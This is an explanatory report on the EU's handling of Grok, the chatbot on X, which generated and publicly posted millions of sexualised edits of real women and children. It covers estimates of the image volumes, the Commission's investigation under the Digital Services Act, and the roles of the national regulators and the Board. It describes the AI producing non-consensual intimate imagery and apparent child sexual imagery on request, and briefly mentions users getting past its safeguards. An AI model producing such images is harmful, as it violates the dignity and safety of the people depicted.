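# The EU's response to Grok's sexualised deepfakes on X: the Commission, the national Coordinators and the European Board for Digital Services

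## What Grok did on X, and who enforces the law

Grok is an AI chatbot that the American company xAI develops and the social network X, formerly Twitter, offers to its users. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The European Union supervises X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms and puts the heaviest ones on the largest. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, backed it on 4 February.

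A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person, authentic or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and in many legal systems the term includes AI-generated imagery. Nudification is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed.

### How Grok fits into X

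Since March 2025 one holding company has owned both xAI and X Corp., which runs X. SpaceX became the parent of that holding company in February 2026. How the two companies' products fit together is less clear than who owns them. The most detailed public account of the products is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a set of findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses.

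People can use Grok in three ways. X Corp. provides a chatbot, "Grok on X", to anyone with an X account. xAI runs an account on X, @Grok, which people can address in a thread much as they would another user. xAI also runs a separate app and website. Only @Grok replies publicly by default. Pictures made with the other two stay private unless the user posts them or shares a link.

Grok on X could generate pictures from August 2024, and @Grok could do so from March 2025. About a month later, users could also tell @Grok to edit an existing picture. In July 2025 xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping the original person's face recognisable after an edit.

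On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including other people's. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that a user hovered over a picture, clicked an icon, typed the change and got the result within seconds. X switched the feature on by default, gave users no way to opt out and did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the button led to the standalone Grok website, where the user edited the picture and could then download the result or post it on X.

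@Grok had been able to edit photographs for some eight months before this button appeared, and the Canadian regulator found that the trouble arose mainly through @Grok. Press accounts still tend to start the story with the button. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), for example, dates the flood of complaints from its release. But the volume of images jumped about a week after that. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok posted on X: 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Publicity probably did at least as much as the button to set off the surge,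 though the two came too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

Grok differed from older nudification tools because it replied in public. An ordinary nudification app gives the user a file, which they must then find somewhere to publish. Grok both altered the picture and published it, usually underneath the victim's own post. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The posts included every kind of request, and at least a quarter were requests for images. Some 95% of all the posts were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. The altered picture therefore tended to appear in front of the people most likely to know its subject.

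xAI played this down before the Canadian regulator. It argued that @Grok involved no new processing of data and merely gave users another way into two existing services, the generation of content and its automatic posting on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada answered that the effect on privacy is different when everyone with access to a thread receives the output. That seems right, and xAI's own description makes the point: automatic posting is the step that turns a private fabrication into a published one.

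The requests ranged from swimwear to explicit sexual scenes. Bouchaud found that in most of the cases involving minors, a teenager, usually a girl, posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked for sexualised versions in the replies. A few images showed children who looked younger than five. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that simple, direct requests were enough. Both may have happened, but if direct requests worked, evasion cannot explain the whole episode.

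### Counting the images

According to the most commonly quoted estimate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in eleven days, and some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) gives the period as 29 December to 8 January.

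CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated in that time. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and imagery of sexual fluids. An AI tool sorted the sample, but accounts differ on how much of the sorting people checked. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes automated tools together with manual review, which confirmed the cases that appeared to involve under-18s. A CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the whole sample "manually reviewed".

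The totals are scaled up from a sample. The counts in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X. Multiplying the 12,995 sexualised images in the sample by 231 gives about 3 million, and multiplying the 101 that appeared to show children gives about 23,000.

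The same counts give a margin of error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For all sexualised images, this is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, and its margin is close to a fifth of the estimate.

| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share | Estimated total | Range from sampling error alone |
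|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images, all ages | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | roughly 19,000 to 28,000 |

These ranges account for sampling error alone. They are valid only if the sample was random and every image was classified correctly. If a net one image in a hundred was misclassified, the larger total would change by about 46,000, which is more than the sampling error. Age is even harder to classify, because a reviewer can judge only how old a person looks, and Grok may have changed that.

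Two other teams also studied Grok's images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualised women. They describe this count as conservative, and it is lower than CCDH's partly because it leaves out men and children.

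The AI Forensics study began earlier and had a narrower scope. Bouchaud gathered 20,000 images that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users, and used a Google model to record whether each showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave matching proportions. In a later sample, AI Forensics found that the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X had begun to restrict the feature.

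The AI Forensics figure for minors is easy to misuse. The model classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, a group that includes some legal adults and many people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the periods and definitions differ, and most of the AI Forensics window fell before the surge. Bouchaud did not scale the results up to a total and said they were not a legal assessment.

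In all three counts, images of people in sexual poses or scant clothing made up a large part of what Grok posted. Only CCDH and Conger and colleagues estimated totals, of about 3 million and at least 1.8 million respectively. None of the three measures how many images were illegal. The DSA has no list of illegal content and relies on other EU law and the laws of the member states, so a bikini picture that meets CCDH's definition may be lawful in one country and criminal in another. As Engadget points out, CCDH did not examine the users' requests, so its estimate includes both altered photographs of real people and scenes that Grok generated from text. The number of victims is also unknown, because one person can appear in many images.

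Commentators have presented CCDH's estimate as more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, with a plausible range that starts near 19,000. It counts images that appear to show sexualised children under CCDH's own definition, not a legal one.

The biggest gap in the data for the European case is that no published total separately counts users in the EU or people in the EU whom the images depicted. The images certainly depicted some Europeans, since CCDH's sample included a sexualised image of Sweden's deputy prime minister. Most of the requests were in English, but language is a poor guide to where anyone lives.

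Outsiders could also count only what Grok posted in public. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful images, X Corp. replied that it had removed 126 posts following reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such figures for the standalone service. The regulator took no position on the true volume. *Sexualized images on X*, written by Marsh for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's work on it.

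### The law and its enforcers

The DSA protects a platform from liability for most of what users upload, as long as it acts promptly once someone notifies it of illegal content. This arrangement fits Grok badly because it is based on the assumption that users supply the harmful material and the platform only carries it. Here, as AI Forensics observes, a system under the same ownership as the platform made the images.

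Further duties apply to very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X is one of them. These platforms must look for and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of wide harm arising from the service's design, functioning or use. They include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to children's rights. The investigation announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) rests on these duties. Because the image counts can settle little, it matters that a regulator can ask whether X examined and reduced the risks without first proving how many of 3 million images broke the law.

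The duties apply to X, so they may not cover all of Grok. AI Forensics considers the standalone app and website to be outside the DSA. @Grok and the chatbot inside X are much more closely tied to the platform. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X therefore had to include it when assessing risks.

The Commission is the main supervisor of very large platforms and can investigate and fine them. Each member state also has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the DSA. X has its EU base in Dublin, so its Coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Coordinators in other member states, such as Spain or Poland, do not lead the supervision of X.

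The Board has existed since 17 February 2024. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services* describes it as an independent advisory group of the national Coordinators, chaired by the Commission. The Commission calls the meetings, prepares the agenda and provides administrative and analytical support, but has no vote. Under the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, each member state has one vote and the Board decides by simple majority.

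The European Board for Digital Services works to keep enforcement consistent across the EU, contributes to guidelines and helps supervise the largest platforms. At a typical meeting, its eighteenth, held in Brussels on 15 April 2026, members discussed the protection of minors and their own working methods and shared news of enforcement (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The Board advises the Coordinators and the Commission, but it cannot itself open a case against X, order changes to Grok or impose a fine.

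## How the Commission secured evidence and opened a case

On 19 September 2025, three months before the surge of sexualised images, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, according to the press release on the January case, which IT-Online reprinted. Some of the questions concerned antisemitic posts that @Grok had published in mid-2025. The Commission had already asked X in March 2024 about the risks of spreading AI-generated content, and X answered that April. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X €120 million in an earlier case, describes that exchange.

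Under Article 67 of the DSA, the Commission can ask a platform for information by simple request or by formal decision. A platform need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover if its answer is false or misleading. If the request is made by decision, the Commission can also penalise the platform for not answering. Neither kind of request obliges the platform to change its service, and the Commission gets only the information it asks for. The September request may still affect the outcome, because the Commission can fine X for a breach only if X acted intentionally or negligently, and after 19 September X could hardly claim it did not know that the regulator had concerns about Grok.

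The Commission's public warnings began on 5 January 2026, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that sexual images of childlike figures made with Grok were illegal and had no place in Europe. The first legally binding step came about three days later, when the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok, reportedly until the end of 2026. It extended a January 2025 order about the spread of illegal content and X's recommender algorithms, which choose the posts users see. The legal basis is Article 72, which lets the Commission make a very large platform keep whatever documents the Commission considers necessary for checking compliance.

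The Commission can learn what X knew about the risks when it launched the editing features only from X's internal papers. The order requires X to keep those papers but not to hand them over, so the Commission still has to ask for them. If X never wrote a risk assessment, there will be none to obtain, though its absence would itself be evidence. The order reportedly expires on 31 December 2026. Because the case is undecided, the Commission has an obvious reason to renew the order, as it did with the 2025 one.

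### Formal proceedings

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings under Article 66. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X sent it an ad hoc risk assessment before launching Grok's features. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening proceedings does not mean it has found a breach.

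The Commission could question X without opening a case. Opening one allowed it to reach a binding result, either by accepting commitments from X or by adopting a non-compliance decision. It also took responsibility for pursuing the suspected breaches away from the national authorities. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case.

On the same day, the Commission widened a case against X that it had opened on 18 December 2023. That case already covered X's handling of illegal content and some risks of its recommender systems. It now covers all the systemic risks of those systems, including those from X's newly announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. The widened case therefore covers Grok's use in choosing which posts people see, whoever wrote them. The new investigation concerns what Grok itself makes and publishes, so a finding in one case would not settle the other.

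### Why the Commission did not impose interim measures

An interim order was the fastest way to force X to change Grok. Under Article 70, the Commission can issue one if the matter is urgent because users risk serious damage, and if it finds *prima facie*, on a first look at the evidence, that the platform has broken the law. The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew, and a platform that disobeys it risks fines and daily penalties.

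European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, called for faster action, as did Ireland's Labour Party in a letter. In response, the Commission said in the press release that it would treat the Grok case as a priority and might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments to its service. By then X had restricted the feature, and AI Forensics had measured a steep fall in the share of images showing people in minimal attire. The Commission seems to have judged that the restrictions had made the case much less urgent.

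That reading of the law is defensible, though it rewards a platform for acting late. The Commission can order interim measures only within proceedings that may lead to a non-compliance decision, and it did not open the Grok case until more than two weeks after the surge. It might have tried to use the 2023 case, which already covered illegal content on X, but that would have invited a dispute over whether it also covered images made by X's own chatbot.

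The critics have a stronger case about what happened next. X's restrictions were voluntary, so X could loosen them at will, whereas an interim order would have made them binding, with penalties for breaches. The *prima facie* condition may also have been fairly easy to meet, since X either submitted a risk assessment before launch or did not. But a missing assessment does not by itself put users in urgent danger. To justify an order in late January, the Commission would have needed evidence that serious harm was continuing or about to return.

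The threat of interim measures can change a company's conduct without an order. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a version of the app, that paid users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme two days later and eventually made a binding commitment to keep it out of the EU. The Commission was less forceful with X, mentioning its power to order interim measures but announcing no plan to use it.

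### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission's next formal step would be to issue preliminary findings setting out the breaches it believes it can prove. X could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission would consult the Board. After that, the Commission could accept binding commitments from X, adopt a non-compliance decision, or close the case if the evidence was insufficient.

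In its earlier case against X, the Commission sent the company five requests for information, interviewed people, ran its own tests of X's interface and met X's representatives four times before reaching its preliminary findings. It sent X the findings on 15 July 2024 and set a deadline of 9 August for a reply, which it extended twice. X's outside advisers spent five working days in a data room on the Commission's premises, where they could read the unredacted file. X replied on 26 September. The Commission had also addressed the findings to Musk, who neither asked to see the file nor replied.

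The decision followed on 5 December 2025. The Commission fined X €45 million for paid blue checkmarks that deceived users about which accounts were authentic, €35 million for a public archive of advertisements that did not work properly, and €40 million for wrongly keeping researchers from public data. X then had between 60 and 90 working days to present its remedies. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) dates the Commission's approval of a plan to mid-July 2026, more than seven months after the decision. A ruling on Grok would probably not change the service immediately either.

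Under Article 82, once the Commission has exhausted its other means of stopping a serious and continuing breach, it can ask the Irish Coordinator to seek a temporary block from a court. It can do so only if the breach also involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. This power is narrower than DW suggests when it reports that the Commission can block a platform in the EU for repeated violations, though DW describes a fine as more likely.

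### How large a fine could be

The DSA caps a fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. The law does not define "provider", and X and the Commission disagree about how much of Musk's business the word covers. X argued in the earlier case that the word covered only its Dublin subsidiary, now called X Internet Unlimited Company, because the Commission had addressed the platform's designation to that company alone.

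The Commission rejected this. It borrowed the idea of a single economic unit from competition law, under which a parent company answers for a subsidiary whose conduct it controls. If the parent owns all the shares, EU courts presume control unless the parent proves otherwise. The decision therefore named four parties as the provider: X Internet Unlimited Company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk himself. To calculate the maximum fine, the Commission counted the turnover of the whole unit that Musk ultimately controls.

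SpaceX was not among the four. The Commission had included it in a "Musk Group" in 2024, along with the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant maker Neuralink, but SpaceX did not own X at the time. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) dates SpaceX's acquisition of xAI to 2 February 2026, a week after the Grok case opened. By the Commission's reasoning, SpaceX is now part of the provider both because Musk controls it and because it is a parent company of X.

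SpaceX's revenue gives a rough estimate of the maximum fine. The company reported $7.8 billion for one quarter, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shows strong growth in its first earnings report since going public*. Four such quarters make $31.2 billion, and 6% of that is about $1.9 billion, or €1.6 billion at the exchange rate of September 2026. This figure is only illustrative, because the law uses a full year's accounts. A decision in 2027 would use the accounts for 2026, and the Commission's approach would also count the revenue of the other companies Musk controls.

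The ceiling also applies to each infringement separately. If the Commission found that X had failed to assess the risks, failed to reduce them and failed to report on them in advance, it could in theory impose three fines of up to 6% each.

The earlier case does not suggest that the Commission would go so far. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the €120 million fine as lower than expected and reported that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. X had supplied turnover figures only for X Holdings Corp., so the Commission could not have calculated the exact maximum fine for the group. The Commission also reduced the fine because the law was new and this was the first decision under it. X would find both arguments harder to use again, and the Commission may treat a further breach as an aggravating factor.

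### The court challenge and the US government

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million decision. X.AI Holdings, a parent company of X, brought its own action on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises eight grounds, three of which dispute the Commission's view of who the provider is. The company argues that the DSA contains no doctrine of a single economic unit, and that the Commission never proved that Musk and the three companies formed one.

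Two of X.AI Holdings' other objections look awkward for the Commission. The company became X's parent only in March 2025, after the Commission had issued its preliminary findings, and it complains that the Commission fined it without lawfully notifying it of them. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed, since the infringements date from August 2023. The Commission can avoid the first problem in the Grok case by addressing its preliminary findings to SpaceX as well. If the court rejects the single economic unit altogether, however, the ceiling on fines could fall to a percentage of X's own much smaller turnover.

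The US government has taken X's side. Vice-President JD Vance objected before the Commission announced the fine, citing rumours that it would punish X "for not engaging in censorship" (Agence France-Presse, on SpaceDaily). On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in the General Court. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

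Regnier replied the next day that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens, and that the Commission enforced them objectively and had plenty of evidence. He did not expect the case to affect trade talks with Washington.

The jurisdictional complaint is weak when applied to X itself, which serves EU users through a company in Dublin. It is stronger for the American parent companies, where it overlaps with X.AI Holdings' argument. The charge of censorship does not fit the 2025 decision well, because that decision concerned misleading checkmarks, an advertising archive and access to data, and did not order X to remove any opinions.

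It would fit the Grok case no better, because two American states are themselves suing over the same images. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia and Oregon filed consumer-protection lawsuits on 23 November against companies including SpaceX, X and SpaceX's AI subsidiary. The subsidiary says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

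### Where the case stands

By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had published no preliminary findings on Grok. Vergnolle, writing that day, treated the outcome as open and warned that failure in a case involving child sexual abuse material would cast doubt on the DSA's use against more contested harms.

Whether the Commission has been slow depends on the comparison. It reached preliminary findings in under seven months in its first case against X, but its 2026 findings against other platforms took far longer.

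| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 7 months |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in its feed | February 2024 | November 2026 | Over 2 years 8 months |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Over 2 years 7 months |
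| X: Grok | January 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | Over 10 months so far |

The findings against TikTok and Meta are a better guide to the Grok case than X's first case, which concerned features that officials could test for themselves, such as the advertising archive's search function. The Grok case depends on how well X assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) similarly faults Meta's analysis of scam advertisements and the steps it took against them. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the earlier TikTok findings as a major test for the law. On 6 November, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported the later findings, which concern a feed that draws users ever deeper into harmful material.

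By that standard the Grok case is not yet late. But the Commission promised to treat it as a priority, and the case started with advantages the others lacked. The Commission had already questioned X about Grok and ordered it to preserve the evidence, and the harm had taken place in public.

The Grok case could still take a long time after preliminary findings. The longest wait in X's first case came at that stage, with more than fourteen months between X's reply and the fine. According to Agence France-Presse, the case appeared to stall as Donald Trump returned to the presidency with Musk at his side, and Euronews (2025) notes that several governments and the former commissioner Thierry Breton criticised the delay. The timing does not prove that politics caused the delay. At the same pace from here, the Grok case would reach preliminary findings in early 2027 and a decision in the summer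 of 2028.

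## What the national Coordinators and the Board could do, and did

Only the Commission can decide the Grok case, but the people in the pictures live all over the EU and are likely to turn first to an authority in their own country. The DSA gives each national Coordinator several ways to act on a very large platform based elsewhere, though none of them allows the Coordinator to order X to change Grok.

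### What a Coordinator can do about X

Anyone in the EU can complain about a breach of the DSA to their own country's Coordinator, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. The Coordinator assesses the complaint and can send it to its counterpart in the country where the platform is based. Germany's Coordinator is an office within the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Most of the complaints it receives concern very large platforms with a base or legal representative in Ireland, so it forwards them to its Irish counterpart, Coimisiún na Meán, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's June 2026 report, *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator*. Users mostly complain about poorly explained restrictions and removals, or about reporting tools that are hard to use. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered could take the same route, but Coimisiún na Meán would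 have to pass a complaint about how X manages risk to the Commission.

Coordinators also appoint trusted flaggers, which are organisations with proven expertise in finding illegal content. Under Article 22 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), platforms must prioritise the flaggers' reports and deal with them without undue delay. By June 2026 the German Coordinator had certified four of 37 applicants.

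Trusted flaggers could do little about a surge on Grok's scale because they report individual items. CCDH estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute worldwide. Removing an image quickly matters a great deal to the person in it, but does not stop the chatbot from making another.

Under Article 65 of the DSA, in the text that Prighter reproduces, a Coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a suspected breach by a very large platform. The Coordinator must have reason to suspect that the platform has broken one of the special duties of very large platforms, or has systematically broken another DSA duty in a way that seriously affects users in the Coordinator's country. The request must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission decides whether to open a case, and it can also open one without a request.

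### What changed on 26 January

When the Commission opened the Grok case, the Coordinators lost their powers to supervise and enforce the DSA over the suspected breaches. *DSA Recital 139*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicate or inconsistent investigations and the risk of punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

In practice the Coordinators had very little power to lose. Article 56, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, lets only the Commission enforce the special duties of very large platforms, including those at issue in the Grok case, whether or not it has opened a case. So even Ireland's Coordinator could not have brought its own case on these points on 25 January.

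National authorities share with the Commission the enforcement of duties that also apply to smaller platforms, such as handling reports of illegal content and protecting minors. But Ireland lost its power over X's suspected breach of the rules on handling reports in 2023, when the Commission opened a case that covered it. Snapchat is a clearer example of a transfer. The Dutch Coordinator began investigating the app in September 2025, and the Commission took over the case on 26 March 2026.

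Once the Commission opened proceedings, the Coordinators also had to send it, without undue delay, any information they held about the suspected breach, according to Prighter's text of Article 66.

Ireland's Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, has a larger role than the others. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, quoted the Commission as saying that it had "closely collaborated" with the regulator in preparing the investigation, and that the regulator would be associated with the investigation under Article 66(3). That paragraph lets the Commission ask any Coordinator concerned for support. A Coordinator that is asked must cooperate, and it may use its own investigative powers over information, people and premises in its country.

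If the Commission asks, Coimisiún na Meán can demand documents from X, inspect its Dublin offices and question its staff there. These powers could matter a good deal because X's EU company is in Dublin. The regulator still cannot rule on whether X broke the law, or fine it.

### What the Coordinators did

In an undated statement on Grok, Coimisiún na Meán said it was working with the Commission and An Garda Síochána, the Irish police. It told people to report images to the police, the national reporting centre Hotline.ie or the platform, and to contact the regulator if they had trouble reporting to the platform.

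In a carefully worded statement, the regulator described *sharing* non-consensual intimate images and *generating* child sexual abuse material as illegal. It left open whether making an intimate image of an adult in private is an offence. This mattered less for @Grok, which posted its pictures publicly.

In *The European Digital Service Committee supports the EC investigation* (2026), Slovenia's Coordinator, the communications agency AKOS, invited users and organisations to send it information about questionable practices involving Grok on X, through an online form or by email. It explained that it can report systemic risks it detects in Slovenia to the Commission. This was sensible for a small regulator, because a national authority is well placed to find victims in its own country, whom the published image counts do not identify.

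The German Coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, went further but took longer. By June it had asked German organisations for information on X and Grok, reviewed and organised what they sent, and passed it to the Commission. It did not say how much material there was or what it showed, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the material was to the case.

The same office had reported on the Grok case much earlier, on 27 January, to its advisory council of academics, campaigners and business representatives. According to the minutes, Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026), the Coordinator said the Commission had opened proceedings because X had not correctly assessed the systemic risks when it introduced Grok. As recorded, that statement is too strong, because the Commission had opened the case only the day before, to find out whether X had assessed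 those risks correctly.

One council member, Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv, used the case to argue against delaying the EU's deadline for labelling deepfakes, then due to take effect in mid-2026. Labels may help with other kinds of deepfake, but they would have done little for Grok's victims, because readers could already see that Grok had made the pictures and the harm did not depend on people believing they were real.

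In France, most of the documented action came from outside Arcom, the media regulator that serves as the national Coordinator. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to involve minors. Bouchaud reports that the group flagged this material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, and that Grok could still make sexualised images of people on 20 January. Arcom's response is not documented. Only online platforms have to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices, so Point de Contact's status would have had no legal effect if the conversations took place in the standalone app, which AI Forensics considers outside the DSA.

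### The Board's meeting of 4 February

The Board held its 17th meeting nine days after the Commission opened the case. The agenda covered the impact of AI chatbots, recent enforcement and future work, according to the Board's description quoted in datalawgy's newsletter *DSA tracker #7*. The meeting also marked the Board's second anniversary.

The Board supported the investigation. According to AKOS, it accepted that AI tools can do good when people use them responsibly, but called it unacceptable to use them to make manipulated sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026) reports that, in the same statement, the Board also called for coordinated action on the new risks from chatbots, reminded platforms of their duties under the DSA, and described AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual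 intimate images as illegal.

The national authorities' view on that last point carries some weight because illegality depends largely on national law. Their agreement makes it harder for X to argue that the Commission is imposing its own taste, though it does not settle whether any particular picture was illegal.

The Board agreed these positions as a body. The published accounts attribute no remarks to individual Coordinators and report no vote, so they do not show whether some members wanted faster action or had doubts about the case. The call for coordinated action was also vague. MLex's summary mentions no joint measure, deadline or division of tasks.

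The Board also backed the "essential role of civil society and trusted flaggers" in enforcement, probably partly in response to US pressure. On 23 December 2025 the US government had announced entry bans that covered the two managing directors of HateAid, a German trusted flagger. One of them was then deputy chair of the German advisory council. In January the German Coordinator told the council that it firmly rejected the implied accusation of political bias in how it certifies such groups. On the day the Board met, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on European regulation as a threat to American speech.

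### The Board's work after February

The European Board for Digital Services no longer mentioned Grok in its press statement on its 18th meeting, on 15 April. It named X only in a list of very large platforms facing enforcement over the protection of minors, along with TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and the pornographic sites. The Board also said that it wanted to streamline its processes to speed up enforcement.

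On 1 July the Board adopted its second annual report on systemic risks, prepared with the Commission. AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026) describes it as a structured overview of the risks that can arise from very large platforms and search engines. Parts of the report's introduction discuss the DSA's risk rules as a safeguard for minors and how the report relates to enforcement (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

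An annual report of this kind was unlikely to produce a verdict on X. The first one, published in November 2025, covered the year to 16 February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released first report*, it carried an explicit notice that it did not assess any company's compliance with the DSA. The reports also depend partly on the risks platforms disclose. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never identified Grok as a potential risk, so the Board would have had to rely on other sources for Grok.

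In September, the Board adopted good practices on Article 18, which obliges hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* lists the sexual abuse and exploitation of children among the crimes covered. The guidance could help police hear of such cases sooner, but it was not a response to Grok, since the Commission had begun consulting on the subject on 18 November 2025, before the surge.

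The European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan Q4/2025 to Q4/2026* includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate material, and covers a period that began before the surge. At the 21st meeting, on 19 November 2026, members spent much of their time on online scams and adopted a plan for 2027 that includes protecting minors and tackling illegal content. The Board's press statement again did not mention Grok. Members also discussed a protocol for crises and incidents, which might be useful the next time a feature goes wrong over a few days, though the Board did not link it to Grok.

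There is little public record of the coordinated action that the Board called for in February. Members may have kept discussing the case even though a press statement did not mention it. The Board has working groups that meet between its regular meetings, and Germany was still sending the Commission material on Grok.

### How much influence the Board has

The Board's support on 4 February had no legal effect and came after the Commission had opened the case. It was still useful, because Coordinators must by law act independently of their governments, and a case backed by 27 independent regulators is harder to dismiss as a political project of the Commission.

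The Board has a formal role once the Commission reaches preliminary findings and consults it. The consultation can be quick. The Commission published its findings against four pornographic platforms on 26 March 2026, and by 15 April the Board had given its views on them and on findings against TikTok. The Board said that evidence from researchers, civil society groups and national authorities had supported the findings. Evidence gathered in Slovenia or Germany could likewise support any findings the Commission reaches on Grok.

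The Board could have more effect after a decision against X. When a very large platform breaks one of its special duties, it must draw up a plan to fix the breach, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion on that plan. X submitted such a plan at the end of April 2026 in the earlier case about advertising and data access, and the German Coordinator helped draft the Board's opinion. A plan for Grok would raise harder questions, such as which edits to images of real people X should block and how to check that it does. National regulators that had handled victims' complaints could help answer them.

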